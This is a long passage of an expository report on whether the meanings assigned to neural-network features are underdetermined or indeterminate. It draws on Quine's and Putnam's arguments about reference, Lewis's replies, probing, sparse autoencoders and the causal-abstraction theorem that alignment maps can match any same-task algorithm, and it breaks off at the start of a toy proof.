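# Whether many concept mappings leave the meaning of learned neural features underdetermined

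## Features, concepts and the mappings between them

Interpretability research tries to explain what trained neural networks have learned and how they get from an input to an output. Much of this work attaches human concepts to parts of a network. For example, researchers may report that one pattern inside a language model stands for the Golden Gate Bridge, and that another stands for positive sentiment or for the truth of a statement. Each report relies on a mapping, a rule that assigns human concepts to the network's internal states. Such mappings are often easy to find, and several can fit the same network equally well, which leaves it unclear which concept an internal state stands for, or whether there is an answer at all. Philosophers of language have faced the same problem with words since the mid-twentieth century, and their proposed solutions appeal to causes, to functions, or to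 the idea that some concepts are more natural than others.

A neural network turns its input, such as a picture or a sentence, into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the one before. Activations are the values of the network's units for a given input. If a layer has *d* units, its activations for one input are a point in *d*-dimensional space, which is why researchers speak of "directions" and "regions" inside a network.

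A feature is a part or pattern of these activations that someone treats as standing for something. In *Position*, a paper about the causal evidence that interpretability claims need, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) list single units, directions in activation space, elements of a learned dictionary, and nodes in a circuit (a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour). Researchers at first favoured single units, but moved away from them because many are polysemantic, meaning that one unit responds to several unrelated concepts. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a feature more strictly, as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. The looser usage suits this report better, because the report asks how a feature gets its concept and the stricter definition assumes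 it already has one.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. *Could the Road to Grounded, Neuro-symbolic AI be Paved with Words-as-Classifiers?* (2025) describes a well-known kind, the concept activation vector, using the example of stripes. The researcher collects one layer's activations for pictures with and without stripes, then trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier defines a direction in activation space, and the researcher takes that direction to be the network's representation of stripes.

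A researcher names a concept before training a probe, whereas a sparse autoencoder is trained without any human concepts. It is a second network that learns to approximate each activation vector *h* as a sum of a few elements from a large dictionary, *h* ≈ *Dz*, where *D* holds the elements (usually many more than *d*) and *z* holds their weights, nearly all of which are zero. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many elements at once. After training, a person or another language model looks at the inputs on which an element is most active and writes a label for it.

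### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" can mean either a direction in the network or what that direction represents, such as stripes in a picture. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates these uses with a standard distinction from the philosophy of mind. The vehicle is the internal state that represents something, and the content is what it represents, which can be an object, a property or a state of affairs. Similarly, the written word "cat" is a vehicle, and the animal is its content. From here on, "feature" means the vehicle.

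Which vehicles a network has depends on its internal organisation, and one can study this without settling what any of them represents. Explaining what a vehicle represents requires what philosophers call a theory of content. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a given representation about cats, rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. They list its relations to inputs, outputs, training examples and other vehicles as candidates for the deciding factor in a network.

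### Concept mappings, and why some are cheap

A concept mapping is a function that assigns each point of activation space a human concept, such as "dog", or none. Every useful mapping is many-to-one, because a concept that applied to only one activation state would be useless. Different photographs of dogs produce slightly different activations, for example, and the mapping must send all of them to "dog". A linear probe does this by assigning "dog" to every state on one side of a boundary. Whoever makes the mapping therefore has to decide which states to group together, including states nobody has yet observed.

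Some mappings exist for almost any network or concept, so finding one shows little. Take a layer with 1,000 units and 1,001 inputs whose activations do not happen to line up in some special way. For any division of those inputs into "yes" and "no", some linear probe reproduces the division without error, whether it separates dogs from everything else or comes from 1,001 coin tosses. A perfect score on the inputs used to fit the probe is therefore no evidence that the layer represents dogs.

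The problem does not vanish with more data. Joshi and colleagues recount the case of BERT, a language model from Google. A linear probe on its activations predicts parts of speech with more than 97% accuracy, which invites the claim that BERT represents nouns and verbs. But John Hewitt and Percy Liang gave probes a control task in which the labels were random, and the probes reached high accuracy on those too. Another team erased the information that a part-of-speech probe relies on and found that BERT's ability to predict words barely suffered. So the mapping existed, and by itself it established neither that the network encodes the concept in any special way nor that the network uses it. (A theorem about alignment maps, functions that re-describe activations so as to match them to an algorithm's variables, extends the worry from single concepts to whole algorithms.)

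Researchers can make it harder to find a mapping between features and concepts that fits. They can test the probe on inputs held out from fitting, compare its score with its score on a control task, or restrict it to a simple form. Each of these rules out some mappings, but usually more than one remains.

### Where the multiplicity lies

"Several mappings fit" can mean different things, and they do not all threaten meaning to the same degree.

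Many concepts can fit one feature. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) describes how a unit in an image network is typically assigned a concept. An optimisation procedure searches for the input that excites the unit most, and the unit counts as representing a concept if a person judges that the concept dominates the resulting image. The procedure has a strong confirmation bias towards human concepts, and the paper speculates that people lack most of the concepts that are useful for pure prediction. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) similarly warns that people's ability to put a descriptive label on a feature does not show that the feature corresponds to the concept, or that the label captures the feature's role in the computation. This kind of multiplicity bears most directly on meaning, because the feature stays fixed while its content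 varies.

Many features can also fit one concept. Joshi and colleagues point out that a linear probe that classifies sentiment with 95% accuracy does not identify a unique sentiment direction, since many other directions may do about as well. Similarly, researchers have found a direction in language models that steers them towards or away from refusing a request, but Barez and colleagues note that the models may also represent refusal elsewhere and in other shapes. Having several features for one concept is fairly harmless on its own, just as "couch" and "sofa" can both be meaningful words for the same thing. It is a problem only when the features disagree about some inputs, because then at most one of them can match the concept exactly.

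Finally, many whole sets of features can fit one network. Training the same sparse autoencoder twice on the same data, with only the random seed changed, can produce very different dictionaries; according to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half the features recur. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) notes that the same intervention on a concept then becomes a different intervention on the network, depending on the dictionary. This casts doubt on the features themselves as well as their meanings, since there is little point in asking what a dictionary element means if an equally good run contains no such element.

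### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

When rival mappings fit everything observed so far, the choice between them may be underdetermined or indeterminate. It is underdetermined if the evidence so far does not decide it, though further evidence might. It is indeterminate if no fact decides it, however much evidence comes in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes indeterminacy as a sceptical thesis, on which nothing objective makes one translation of a term the right one.

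Usage of "underdetermination" varies. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Willard Van Orman Quine*, it concerns rival theories that share *all* their observable consequences. Joshi and colleagues mean rivals that are equally consistent with the *available* evidence, and this report uses that weaker sense.

A rough test distinguishes the two cases. If two rival mappings differ on some possible input, an investigator can produce that input and see which mapping fits, so the choice between them was at worst underdetermined. If they agree on every possible input, no such observation can separate them.

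Suppose a feature either fires or stays silent on each picture in a population of 16. Before any testing, it could fire on any of 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 sets of pictures. A researcher tests ten pictures, and the feature fires on four, all photographs of adult dogs, and stays silent on a cat, a horse, a car, a chair, a tree and a teapot. Each test halves the number of possible sets, so 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 remain, one for each way the feature could respond to the six untested pictures.

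Suppose the six untested pictures show a grown greyhound, a puppy, a wolf, a jackal, a plush toy dog and a bronze statue of a dog. At least four ordinary concepts fit the ten trials but give different predictions for these six pictures.

| Concept | Greyhound | Puppy | Wolf | Jackal | Plush dog | Bronze dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grown dog | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| dog | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
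| member of the dog family | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| dog-shaped thing | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Repeating one of the ten old trials rules out none of the 64 sets, but each new picture halves the number that remain, until one is left. If the feature fires on the greyhound, half of the 64 sets are ruled out, but all four concepts remain possible. The wolf divides the concepts into two pairs. If the feature is silent on the wolf, the puppy decides between "dog" and "grown dog"; if it fires, the plush toy decides between the other two. Two well-chosen trials are therefore enough to pick one concept from the list, while 16 sets still fit the evidence. If the feature was silent on the wolf and fired on the puppy, the remaining concept is "dog". Most of the 16 sets have no ordinary name (for instance, the four dogs from the first ten trials plus the puppy, the jackal and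 the bronze statue). Settling on "dog" at this point may be reasonable, but the observations have not ruled out the other sets.

Now suppose the researcher tries all 16 pictures and the feature fires on the six real dogs and nothing else. Only one set is left, but more than one concept may still fit it. If those six dogs wear collars and no other animal in the population does, "animal with a collar" has exactly the same instances as "dog". A seventeenth picture, of a cat with a collar, would separate the two concepts, so the choice was only underdetermined, because the population was too small. For other pairs of concepts, enlarging the population doesn't help. Every triangle with three equal sides has three equal angles, and vice versa. A feature that fires on all and only such triangles fits "equal-sided" and "equal-angled" equally well, and no drawing could separate them. Yet they seem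 to be different concepts, since a pupil can grasp one before learning that it coincides with the other.

Agreement on every input is necessary for indeterminacy, but it does not settle the triangle case, because indeterminacy also requires that no other fact decides between the two readings. The network might compute the feature from the lengths of the sides, and a researcher might find that disabling the parts that respond to angles leaves the feature unchanged. One might hold that this fact about causes inside the network favours "equal-sided". Quine and Hilary Putnam argued that the situation is worse for words than in the triangle case, since a permutation of objects can change what every word refers to without changing the truth value of any sentence.

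The example of the 16 pictures also assumes that the feature makes no mistakes. Had it fired on the plush toy, the researcher could have concluded either that it means "dog-shaped thing" or that it means "dog" and fired on the toy by mistake. Both interpretations fit the same firings but differ on when the feature should fire, which cannot be determined by counting firings.

### Two views of reference

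Theories of reference differ on what could supply the missing fact. On a deflationary theory, there is nothing more to reference than the instances of a schema, such as "'Socrates' designates Socrates", the example in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Applying the schema to a term from outside one's own language requires translating the term first, and for a feature the translation would be a label someone has already accepted.

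Inflationary theories hold that reference is a substantive relation between a representation and a thing, and that a theory can explain the nature of this relation. For example, one of four models in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on reference traces a word's use back along a causal chain to an original naming. If a relation like this connects features to the world, it might single out one concept among those that fit every input.

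The first question is whether the concepts that pass all the tests leave a feature's meaning unsettled on both of these views or only on one. The second is whether causes, functions or the naturalness of concepts can select among them, as the inflationary view requires.

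## Why reference might be indeterminate: the arguments of Quine and Putnam

The American philosophers W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam argued that even all the facts about how people use a language leave open what its words refer to. Quine started from translation, in *Word and Object* (1960) and *Ontological Relativity* (1969). Putnam started from mathematical logic, in a lecture to logicians and then in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). Both proposed alternative referents for ordinary words. Some of these are present wherever the ordinary referent is, while others may be far away from it. This difference matters a lot when we apply the arguments to neural features instead of words.

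### Quine's "gavagai"

Quine imagined a linguist who has to translate a language without a dictionary, an interpreter or any related language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker exclaims "Gavagai". The obvious translation is "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached rabbit part, such as a leg still joined to its rabbit, and a rabbit stage, a brief slice of the rabbit's life. A speaker whose word applied to rabbit parts or rabbit stages would say "Gavagai" on exactly the same occasions. Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of it.

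The linguist could ask questions instead. Suppose she points to a rabbit's ear, then to its tail, and asks whether this is the same gavagai as that. If the speaker says yes, "rabbit part" seems to fail, because an ear and a tail are different parts. But she first had to work out which expression means "same", and someone who prefers "rabbit part" can translate that expression as "belongs to the same rabbit as", which makes "yes" the right answer. Colour words need similar treatment. Speakers may deny that a brown rabbit with one white foot is a "white gavagai", although the foot is a white rabbit part. The defender of "rabbit part" then takes the colour word, in this combination, to mean "belonging to a white rabbit". The translation gets clumsier with each adjustment, but it still fits everything the speakers do.

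So far this might be mere underdetermination. Rival theories in physics can also fit the same observations, and Quine thought that one of them could still be right. George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, explains why Quine drew a stronger conclusion about reference. Quine denied that "refers to" stands for a hidden natural relation, as "is the father of" does. Two hypotheses about who a child's father is may fit all the evidence, yet only one of them is true. On Quine's view, to claim that a foreign word refers to rabbits is to propose translating it as "rabbit", and a translation only has to fit the speakers' observable behaviour. If two translations both fit it, no further fact makes one right and the other wrong.

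The inference from "many translations fit" to "no fact makes one of them correct" therefore depends on a premise about what reference is. Anyone who holds an inflationary theory of reference will reject that premise, because on such a theory reference is a further relation, beyond fit, that one translation could get right.

Quine exempted a speaker's own language from the indeterminacy. In English, "'rabbit' refers to rabbits" is trivial, and George argues that this is consistent with the rest of Quine's view. A speaker who seriously asks whether her word "rabbit" refers to rabbits must be asking how to translate it into another language, whose words she then takes for granted. Quine wanted to test translations against speakers' dispositions to assent to or dissent from sentences, and he wanted assent to be publicly observable, but George objects that Quine never managed to say what observable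 thing assent is. Researchers who study networks are better off here because they can record activations directly.

### Proxy functions

Undetached rabbit parts and rabbit stages are closely related to rabbits, but in *Ontological Relativity* and later work Quine described a general method that can give much stranger results. A proxy function assigns every object a proxy, which is also an object, and no two objects share the same one. Quine then reinterprets the whole language at once, so that each name refers to the proxy of its old referent and each predicate applies to the proxies of the things it used to apply to.

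A course handout, *Ontological relativity II* (2019), gives an example using the sentence "Harry is tall" and a proxy function that assigns to each thing the rest of the world. On the new reading, "Harry" refers to everything except Harry, and "is tall" applies to whatever is left of the world when a tall thing is removed. The world without Harry is the world without a tall thing exactly when Harry is tall, so the sentence keeps its truth value. Any other function would also work, as long as it gives no two things the same proxy.

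### Putnam's permutation

A permutation is a proxy function that only reshuffles the things already under discussion. In a small example, the domain (the collection of things the language is about) consists of a dog, a cat and a horse. The language has the names "Rex", "Tom" and "Bess" for them, in that order, and one predicate, "is a dog". The permutation sends the dog to the cat, the cat to the horse and the horse to the dog.

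| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Rex" | the dog | the cat |
| "Tom" | the cat | the horse |
| "Bess" | the horse | the dog |
| "is a dog" | applies to the dog only | applies to the cat only |
| "Rex is a dog" | true | true |
| "Tom is a dog" | false | false |
| "Bess is a dog" | false | false |

The permutation changes what every expression refers to, but not the truth value of any sentence in the table. Sentences built from these with "not", "and" or "or" also keep their truth values, which depend only on the truth values of their parts. "Something is a dog" and "Exactly one thing is a dog" are true on both interpretations, because the predicate applies to exactly one thing on each. "Rex is Tom" is false on both, because the permutation never sends two things to the same thing.

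In general, let π be the permutation, *a* the old referent of a name and *F* the set of things a predicate used to apply to. The name now refers to π(*a*), and the predicate applies to π(*F*), the set of things to which π sends the members of *F*. Since *a* is in *F* exactly when π(*a*) is in π(*F*), every simple sentence keeps its truth value. It follows step by step that longer sentences do too. If the language has words for relations, the same argument works with pairs of things. Three things can be rearranged in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so six interpretations agree about every sentence of this little language.

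One might object that the two interpretations agree only about how things actually are. In the table, "Rex is a dog" concerns a dog on one reading and a cat on the other, and the two animals could have fared differently. Putnam dealt with this in *Reason, Truth and History*, using the sentence "A cat is on a mat". His new interpretation depends on the circumstances:

- If some cat is on some mat and some cherry is on some tree, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to trees.
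- If some cat is on some mat but no cherry is on any tree, both words apply to what they ordinarily apply to.
- If no cat is on any mat, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to quarks.

In the last case, the sentence is false, as it should be, because no cherry sits on a quark. In the first two cases, it is true. The reinterpreted sentence is therefore true in exactly the circumstances in which a cat is on a mat, yet "cat" refers to cherries in the actual world, where cats lie on mats and cherries hang on trees.

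### From permutations to an argument about reference

The table shows that many interpretations make the same sentences true. The conclusion that reference is indeterminate also requires the claim that nothing apart from the truth of sentences selects an interpretation. Putnam (1980) argued for this claim in *Models and Reality*, the printed version of his lecture. His argument can be laid out as follows.

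1. Unless the mind has mysterious powers of latching on to things, only two constraints can fix how to interpret a language. One is theoretical: the interpretation must make true the theory that speakers accept, or would accept if inquiry went ideally. The other is operational: it must agree with what they observe and measure.
2. Some interpretation meets both constraints. A theorem of logic guarantees that any consistent theory has a model, meaning an interpretation on which all its sentences are true. If the theory agrees with observation, one can put the observed things themselves into the model in place of whatever stood in for them.
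3. Any interpretation that meets both constraints is an intended one, since nothing else is left that could disqualify it.
4. Many different interpretations meet both constraints, and they disagree about every term that observation does not pin down. So no such term has a determinate reference.

Putnam drew a further conclusion, that an ideal theory could not be false, because it is true on every intended interpretation.

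In this version of the argument, the reference of words for observable things remains partly fixed. "Red" still refers to the red things that people can see, but the reference of "electron" is indeterminate. Putnam then repeated the argument with sensations as the only observations, and the reference of "cat" and "dog" became indeterminate too.

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, pointed out that the argument needs little beyond the reshuffling, so the theorem in the second step matters less than it seems to. If a theory has a model, one can copy the model onto any large enough collection of things, and the copy makes the same sentences true. So any world can satisfy any theory, unless the world has too few things in it or the theory contradicts itself. Lewis, a realist, found this conclusion incredible and blamed the idea that an intended interpretation is simply whichever one makes the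 total theory true.

Putnam did not accept that "cat" has no determinate reference either. According to PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument*, he meant the result as a reductio (a refutation by absurd consequences) of metaphysical realism, the view that even an ideal theory might be false. He denied that a language with a complete pattern of use still lacks an interpretation. In his view, someone who knows how to use "cat" already understands it, and can dismiss the permuted interpretation because nobody intends "cat" to refer to dogs. Putnam thought a metaphysical realist could not give this answer, because the realist would still have to explain what fixes the reference of the words in the answer.

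### Newman's older objection

Lewis traced the argument to the mathematician M. H. A. Newman, who in 1928 criticised Bertrand Russell's theory that people know only the structure of the external world. According to Russell, they know that the things in it stand in relations with a certain pattern, but not which relations these are.

Newman objected that knowledge of this sort is almost empty. In logic, a relation is any set of pairs. Suppose someone claims that some relation puts three unseen things in order, from first to third. If the things are a teapot, the planet Mars and a penguin, the pairs (teapot, Mars), (Mars, penguin) and (teapot, penguin) form such a relation. Any three things can be paired in this way, so the claim conveys only that there are at least three things.

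Newman argued about knowledge and Putnam about reference, but in both arguments a predicate or relation word can stand for any collection, however miscellaneous. A theory can then be wrong about the world only by getting the number of things wrong. Lewis eventually responded by ruling out most of those collections as not natural enough.

### "Just more theory"

A more common reaction is to add causation to the constraints on reference. On this proposal, "dog" refers to dogs because dogs cause people to use the word. Putnam replied that adding a causal theory of reference to the rest of science just adds more theory, and the larger theory has permuted interpretations too.

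The little language of the table shows how the reply works. We can add people's utterances of "Rex" to its domain and the word "causes" to its vocabulary, then extend the permutation so that it maps each utterance to itself. On the ordinary interpretation, "causes" holds between the dog and the utterances of "Rex". On the permuted one, it holds between the cat and those utterances. So the sentence "Rex causes the utterances of 'Rex'" is true on both. The general claim that a name refers to what causes its use is also true on both, provided that "refers" shifts along with "causes". Putnam concluded that a theory that uses the word "causes" cannot attach "dog" to dogs unless something already attaches "causes" to causing.

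Lewis answered that this misunderstands what a constraint is. The causal proposal requires an interpretation to assign to each name the thing that in fact causes its use, rather than to make the causal theory come out true. The permuted interpretation assigns the cat to "Rex", but the cat does not cause people's uses of "Rex", so the interpretation breaks the constraint even though it makes every sentence of the causal theory true.

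Lewis also tried to explain why Putnam's reply seems hard to beat. A challenger asks how determinate reference is possible, and a respondent names some constraint. The challenger then asks how the words of that answer got their reference. If the respondent repeats his answer, he begs the question, and if he gives a new one, he faces a new challenge. He cannot win the exchange, but he may still have described the true constraint, in words whose reference that constraint fixes.

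According to Lewis, a deeper source of Putnam's reply is the idea that people fix reference by stipulation. Putnam wrote that "We interpret our languages or nothing does." If that were right, any constraint on reference would be something people say or think, and so would be more theory. Lewis took the paradox as a reason to give up the idea. He also noted that Putnam did not apply the reply to philosophers who credit the mind with a special power of grasping objects. A theory of grasping is also a theory, so by Putnam's own standard it should be as open to the reply as a theory of causes.

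Lewis's answer is the stronger of the two. Putnam's reply succeeds only if a constraint has to work by being accepted, which is the point in dispute. His treatment of "causes" shows that a sentence about causation can be true on a permuted interpretation, but not that the interpretation respects the causal facts. Lewis did rely on the ordinary meaning of "causes" when he stated the constraint, but Putnam also relied on the ordinary meanings of his words when he described the permuted interpretation as one on which "cat" refers to dogs. If Putnam's words had no determinate meaning, he would not have described a definite rival interpretation.

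However, Lewis showed only that some constraint could help fix reference, without establishing any particular one. He believed that one exists because he found the alternative absurd, which will not persuade a reader who finds Quine's conclusion tolerable. He also had doubts about purely causal accounts, which he thought worked well in many cases and badly in others. And Putnam is still right that nobody can fix what a word refers to merely by writing down a theory of reference.

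### Permuted labels for features

These arguments threaten some accounts of content more than others. In *The Inscrutability of Reference*, the philosopher J. Robert G. Williams (2005) regards them as a problem especially for interpretationism, the view that a system's contents are whatever the best overall interpretation of it assigns. He argues that, on this view, there may be no fact about whether "London" refers to London or to Sydney.

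For a neural network, the argument would begin with a labelling scheme that pairs each feature with a concept. It would assume that only the fit of the whole scheme to the network fixes what the features mean, and that permuted schemes fit equally well. If both are true, no feature has a determinate meaning. Putnam came close to this argument when he discussed the idea that the brain computes in an inner language and understands it only by running a program. He observed that a program deals only with what is inside the computer, so it is hard to see how it could determine which outside things the words of the inner language apply to.

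Whether permuted schemes fit equally well depends on what they have to fit. Suppose a network has three features, and activity in either feature 1 or feature 2 raises activity in feature 3. A researcher labels them "dog", "cat" and "animal". As with the three animals, there are six ways to assign the labels.

Suppose a scheme fits if some relation among the concepts has the same pattern as the connections among the features. Then all six schemes fit, for Newman's reason that any set of pairs of concepts counts as a relation, so one can always choose pairs that match the pattern. Now suppose a connection from one feature to another has to match a specific relation, that everything under the first concept also falls under the second. All dogs and all cats are animals, but not all animals are dogs, so feature 3 has to be "animal". The labels "dog" and "cat" can still trade places, which leaves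 two schemes. Finally, suppose the researcher shows the network a photograph of a dog, and feature 1 becomes active but feature 2 does not. If a scheme also has to match features to the inputs that activate them, only the original one is left.

A defender of permutation can try Putnam's reply here, but it changes only the meaning of reports about features. Under the scheme that labels feature 1 "cat", the report "The feature labelled 'cat' responds to photographs of cats" is false on the ordinary reading, but it becomes true if "photographs of cats" applies to photographs of dogs. On either reading, the same image file went into the network and feature 1 was active on it. Activation is the sort of constraint Lewis had in mind, since it operates whether or not anyone describes it. No one stipulated that the feature should respond to that photograph, so the idea that people make reference by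 decision has even less appeal here than it has for words.

The second premise is therefore false whenever fit includes the inputs that activate a feature. It is true only if fit is purely internal to the network, in which case it is unsurprising that the scheme fails to connect the network with anything outside it.

Activation does not rule out every rival, however. The rivals in the "gavagai" story survive because every photograph of a dog is also a photograph of undetached dog parts and of a dog stage, just as every equal-sided triangle is also equal-angled. A feature that responds to one therefore responds to the others. Even Quine's stranger proxies, such as the whole world except the dog, can survive if all that counts is which things accompany the activation. The rest of the world is present whenever a dog stands in front of the camera. Requiring that the light reaching the camera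 came from the thing represented would exclude the rest of the world, but not the dog's parts, since some of the light came from them. Lewis himself allowed that naturalness might do little to favour rabbits over rabbit parts.

These leftover rivals are much less alarming than the permuted ones. Lewis distinguished moderate indeterminacy, in which the rival interpretations have much in common, from the radical kind, and he accepted that the moderate kind exists. A person who uses a feature to find photographs of dogs will find the same photographs even if the feature represents undetached dog parts, but would be badly misled if it represented cats.

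The case of a language model is harder, because its inputs are text. A feature may be active on "dog", "puppy" and "the spaniel next door", which ties it to those words but does not by itself tie it to dogs. If we permuted the animals that the words stand for, every text would stay the same, and so would every activation. The constraint still has some effect, since a scheme cannot plausibly give the feature and the word "dog" different subjects. But whether the feature is about dogs then depends on whether the word is, and that depends on the people who wrote the text. The model's inputs reflect only indirectly what caused those people to use the word.

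### A "wolf" that tracks snow

*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) applies Quine's argument to machine learning. It discusses an image classifier, described by Ribeiro et al. (2016), that came to treat snowy landscapes as pictures of wolves because every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow. Demichelis compares the classifier with Quine's linguist. Both encounter a word alongside several things and must infer which one it designates, so on this view it is unsurprising that "wolf" designates snow for the classifier.

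The comparison is apt for the system during training, because the labelled photographs fitted "wolf" and "snow" equally well, just as the occasions for "Gavagai" fitted "rabbit" and "rabbit part". But a photograph of a wolf on grass, or of a snowy field with no animal in it, would have distinguished "wolf" from "snow", whereas no photograph could show a rabbit without a rabbit part. The training data therefore left the choice underdetermined, but not inscrutable in Quine's sense.

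Demichelis concludes more broadly that the search for the rule by which a system applies a label is bound to fail, because language use does not follow rules that anyone could state in full. The wolf example supports this poorly, because investigators found what the classifier was responding to, and its rule of thumb was simple enough to state in one word.

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) describes the same classifier as having learned the label "wolf" to mean the snow in the background. One could equally describe it as using "wolf" to mean wolves, as its trainers did, and applying the word wrongly to snowy fields. As with the dog feature and the plush toy, neither the new photographs nor more activations would help to choose between the two descriptions. An account of error might, but causal theories have difficulty providing one.

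## How any network can be matched to any algorithm

The inputs that activate a feature rule out most permuted labels, and we would expect the feature's role in the network to rule out more. Suppose a network decides whether two pictures show the same animal by classifying each animal and then comparing the results. A feature used in classifying has a different role from one used in comparing, and that difference might help settle what each feature means. But this only helps if there is a fact about which steps the network goes through. Putnam argued that such facts carry little information about physical systems in general, because nearly every system goes through the steps of nearly every program.

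### Stones, walls and programs

In the 1960s, Putnam proposed that a physical system runs a program if its physical states can be mapped to the program's states so that the transitions match. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that this condition is far too easy to meet. Suppose a program alternates between two states, ON and OFF, and a stone warming in the sun has temperatures of 20.1, 20.2, 20.3 and 20.4 degrees at four successive minutes. If we map 20.1 and 20.3 to ON, and 20.2 and 20.4 to OFF, the stone passes through ON, OFF, ON and OFF, just as the program does. This method requires only that the stone never return to an earlier state. John Searle similarly suggested in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that the wall behind his back contains some pattern of moving molecules with the same structure as a word-processing program.

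Programs that respond to inputs are harder to match to an object like a stone, which has no way to receive those inputs. For these programs, Putnam argued that any system with a given input-output behavior counts as running every program with that behavior.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), he proposed that a program's state has several components, each of which must correspond to its own part of the physical system. These parts must also affect one another as the components do, even in circumstances that never arise. Suppose the ON/OFF program has a switch that stops the alternation. A stone that runs this program must then have a separate part that acts as the switch, and changing that part must stop the alternation. The list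 of four temperatures includes no such part.

Many philosophers assumed that conditions of this kind had refuted the triviality arguments. Neural networks are a good way to test this assumption because researchers can record every activation and overwrite any of them during a computation.

### Causal abstraction and alignment maps

Causal abstraction makes precise the idea that a system runs an algorithm if it shares the algorithm's causal structure. The standard example is a task from animal psychology. The input is two pairs, such as a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. An obvious algorithm has two variables, "first pair matches" and "second pair matches", each 1 or 0, and answers "yes" when they are equal.

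To intervene on the algorithm is to set a variable to some value and let the later steps run as usual. To intervene on the network is to overwrite some of its activations. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if some translation makes the two kinds of intervention agree. Let *L* be the network, *H* the algorithm, *i* an intervention on the network, ω(*i*) the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and τ the translation of network states into algorithm states. The condition is

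τ(result of running *L* under *i*) = result of running *H* under ω(*i*).

Intervening on the network and then translating the outcome must lead to the same state as translating the intervention and then carrying it out on the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues describe a small hand-built network that meets the condition for the pairs task. If numbers *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> encode the two shapes, one unit computes *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> and another computes *x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>, with negative results replaced by 0. Both units are 0 if the shapes match, and one is above 0 if they differ. The two units form a block that corresponds to the variable "first pair matches". A map from the block to the variable sends (0, 0) to 1 and pairs such as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.3, 0) to 0. This map is many-to-one, as every useful concept mapping is.

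In trained networks, information about one variable is usually spread over many units, which also carry information about other variables. An alignment map φ re-describes each layer's activations as a new list of numbers of the same length. The researcher then assigns blocks of these numbers, rather than blocks of units, to the algorithm's variables. A rotation of activation space is a simple example of such a map.

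The alignment map is one-to-one, so its inverse φ<sup>−1</sup> always recovers the original activations. The many-to-one step comes afterwards, when a block's numbers determine the variable's value. Most of the trouble comes from the alignment map, even though it loses no information.

Researchers test a proposed match with interchange interventions. One trial goes as follows.

1. Run the network on a base input and on a source input, and re-describe the activations of some layer in both runs.
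2. In the base run, replace the block for one variable with the same block from the source run.
3. Apply φ<sup>−1</sup> to turn the result back into activations, and let the network finish.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two answers.

Suppose the base input has two different shapes and two different faces, so the right answer is "yes", and the source input has two matching shapes. After the swap, the algorithm's values are 1 for "first pair matches" and 0 for "second pair matches", so it answers "no". The trial succeeds if the network also answers "no". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials that succeed.

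In practice, researchers train the alignment map to make such trials succeed and then measure its accuracy on new ones. They don't have to write down the many-to-one map from blocks to values, because the trials compare only final answers.

Other notions of causal abstraction are also in use. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) bring several notions into one formal framework and report no consensus on which to use in a given situation. They also propose a stricter one, which requires each separate mechanism of the algorithm to match a part of the lower-level system.

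### The theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if one places no limit on the alignment map. They proved that a perfect match then always exists, under five assumptions:

- **Countable inputs.** One could list all possible inputs as a first, a second, a third and so on. This holds for all finite texts and for all digital images of a fixed size.
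- **No lost information.** Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- **Reachable answers.** For every layer and every possible answer, some state of that layer makes the network give that answer.
- **Enough room.** The network has enough layers and units to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
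- **Success at the task.** The network gives the correct answer to every input.

The conclusion is that some alignment map makes every interchange intervention on the network agree with the algorithm. This holds when the swapped values come from actual inputs or earlier swaps, as they do in researchers' trials.

Networks usually compress differences between inputs without removing them. This supports the assumption about lost information, which may look the least plausible because a classifier seems to discard most of its input. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, lose no information at the start of training, with probability one, if computer rounding is ignored. They also passed 1,280,000 inputs through a small trained network, and no two produced the same activations.

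The theorem applies only when the network and the algorithm solve the same task, so they agree on every input before anyone constructs a map. It covers every algorithm that computes the same function as the network, but it would not match a network that recognises dogs to an algorithm that adds numbers. The popular summary "any network implements any algorithm" would therefore be too broad.

This result is close to Putnam's claim about programs with inputs and outputs, but it holds under a standard that includes causes and interventions, which he did not consider. It also resembles Newman's objection to Russell, with alignment maps in place of relations. If any one-to-one function counts as an alignment map, then saying that a network implements an algorithm tells us only that the network gives the right answers and is large enough.

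### How the proof works

A toy case shows the main idea. Suppose the pairs task has only four inputs:

| Input | First pair | Second pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | matches | matches | yes |
| 2 | matches | differs | no |
| 3 | differs | matches | no |
| 4 | differs | differs | yes |

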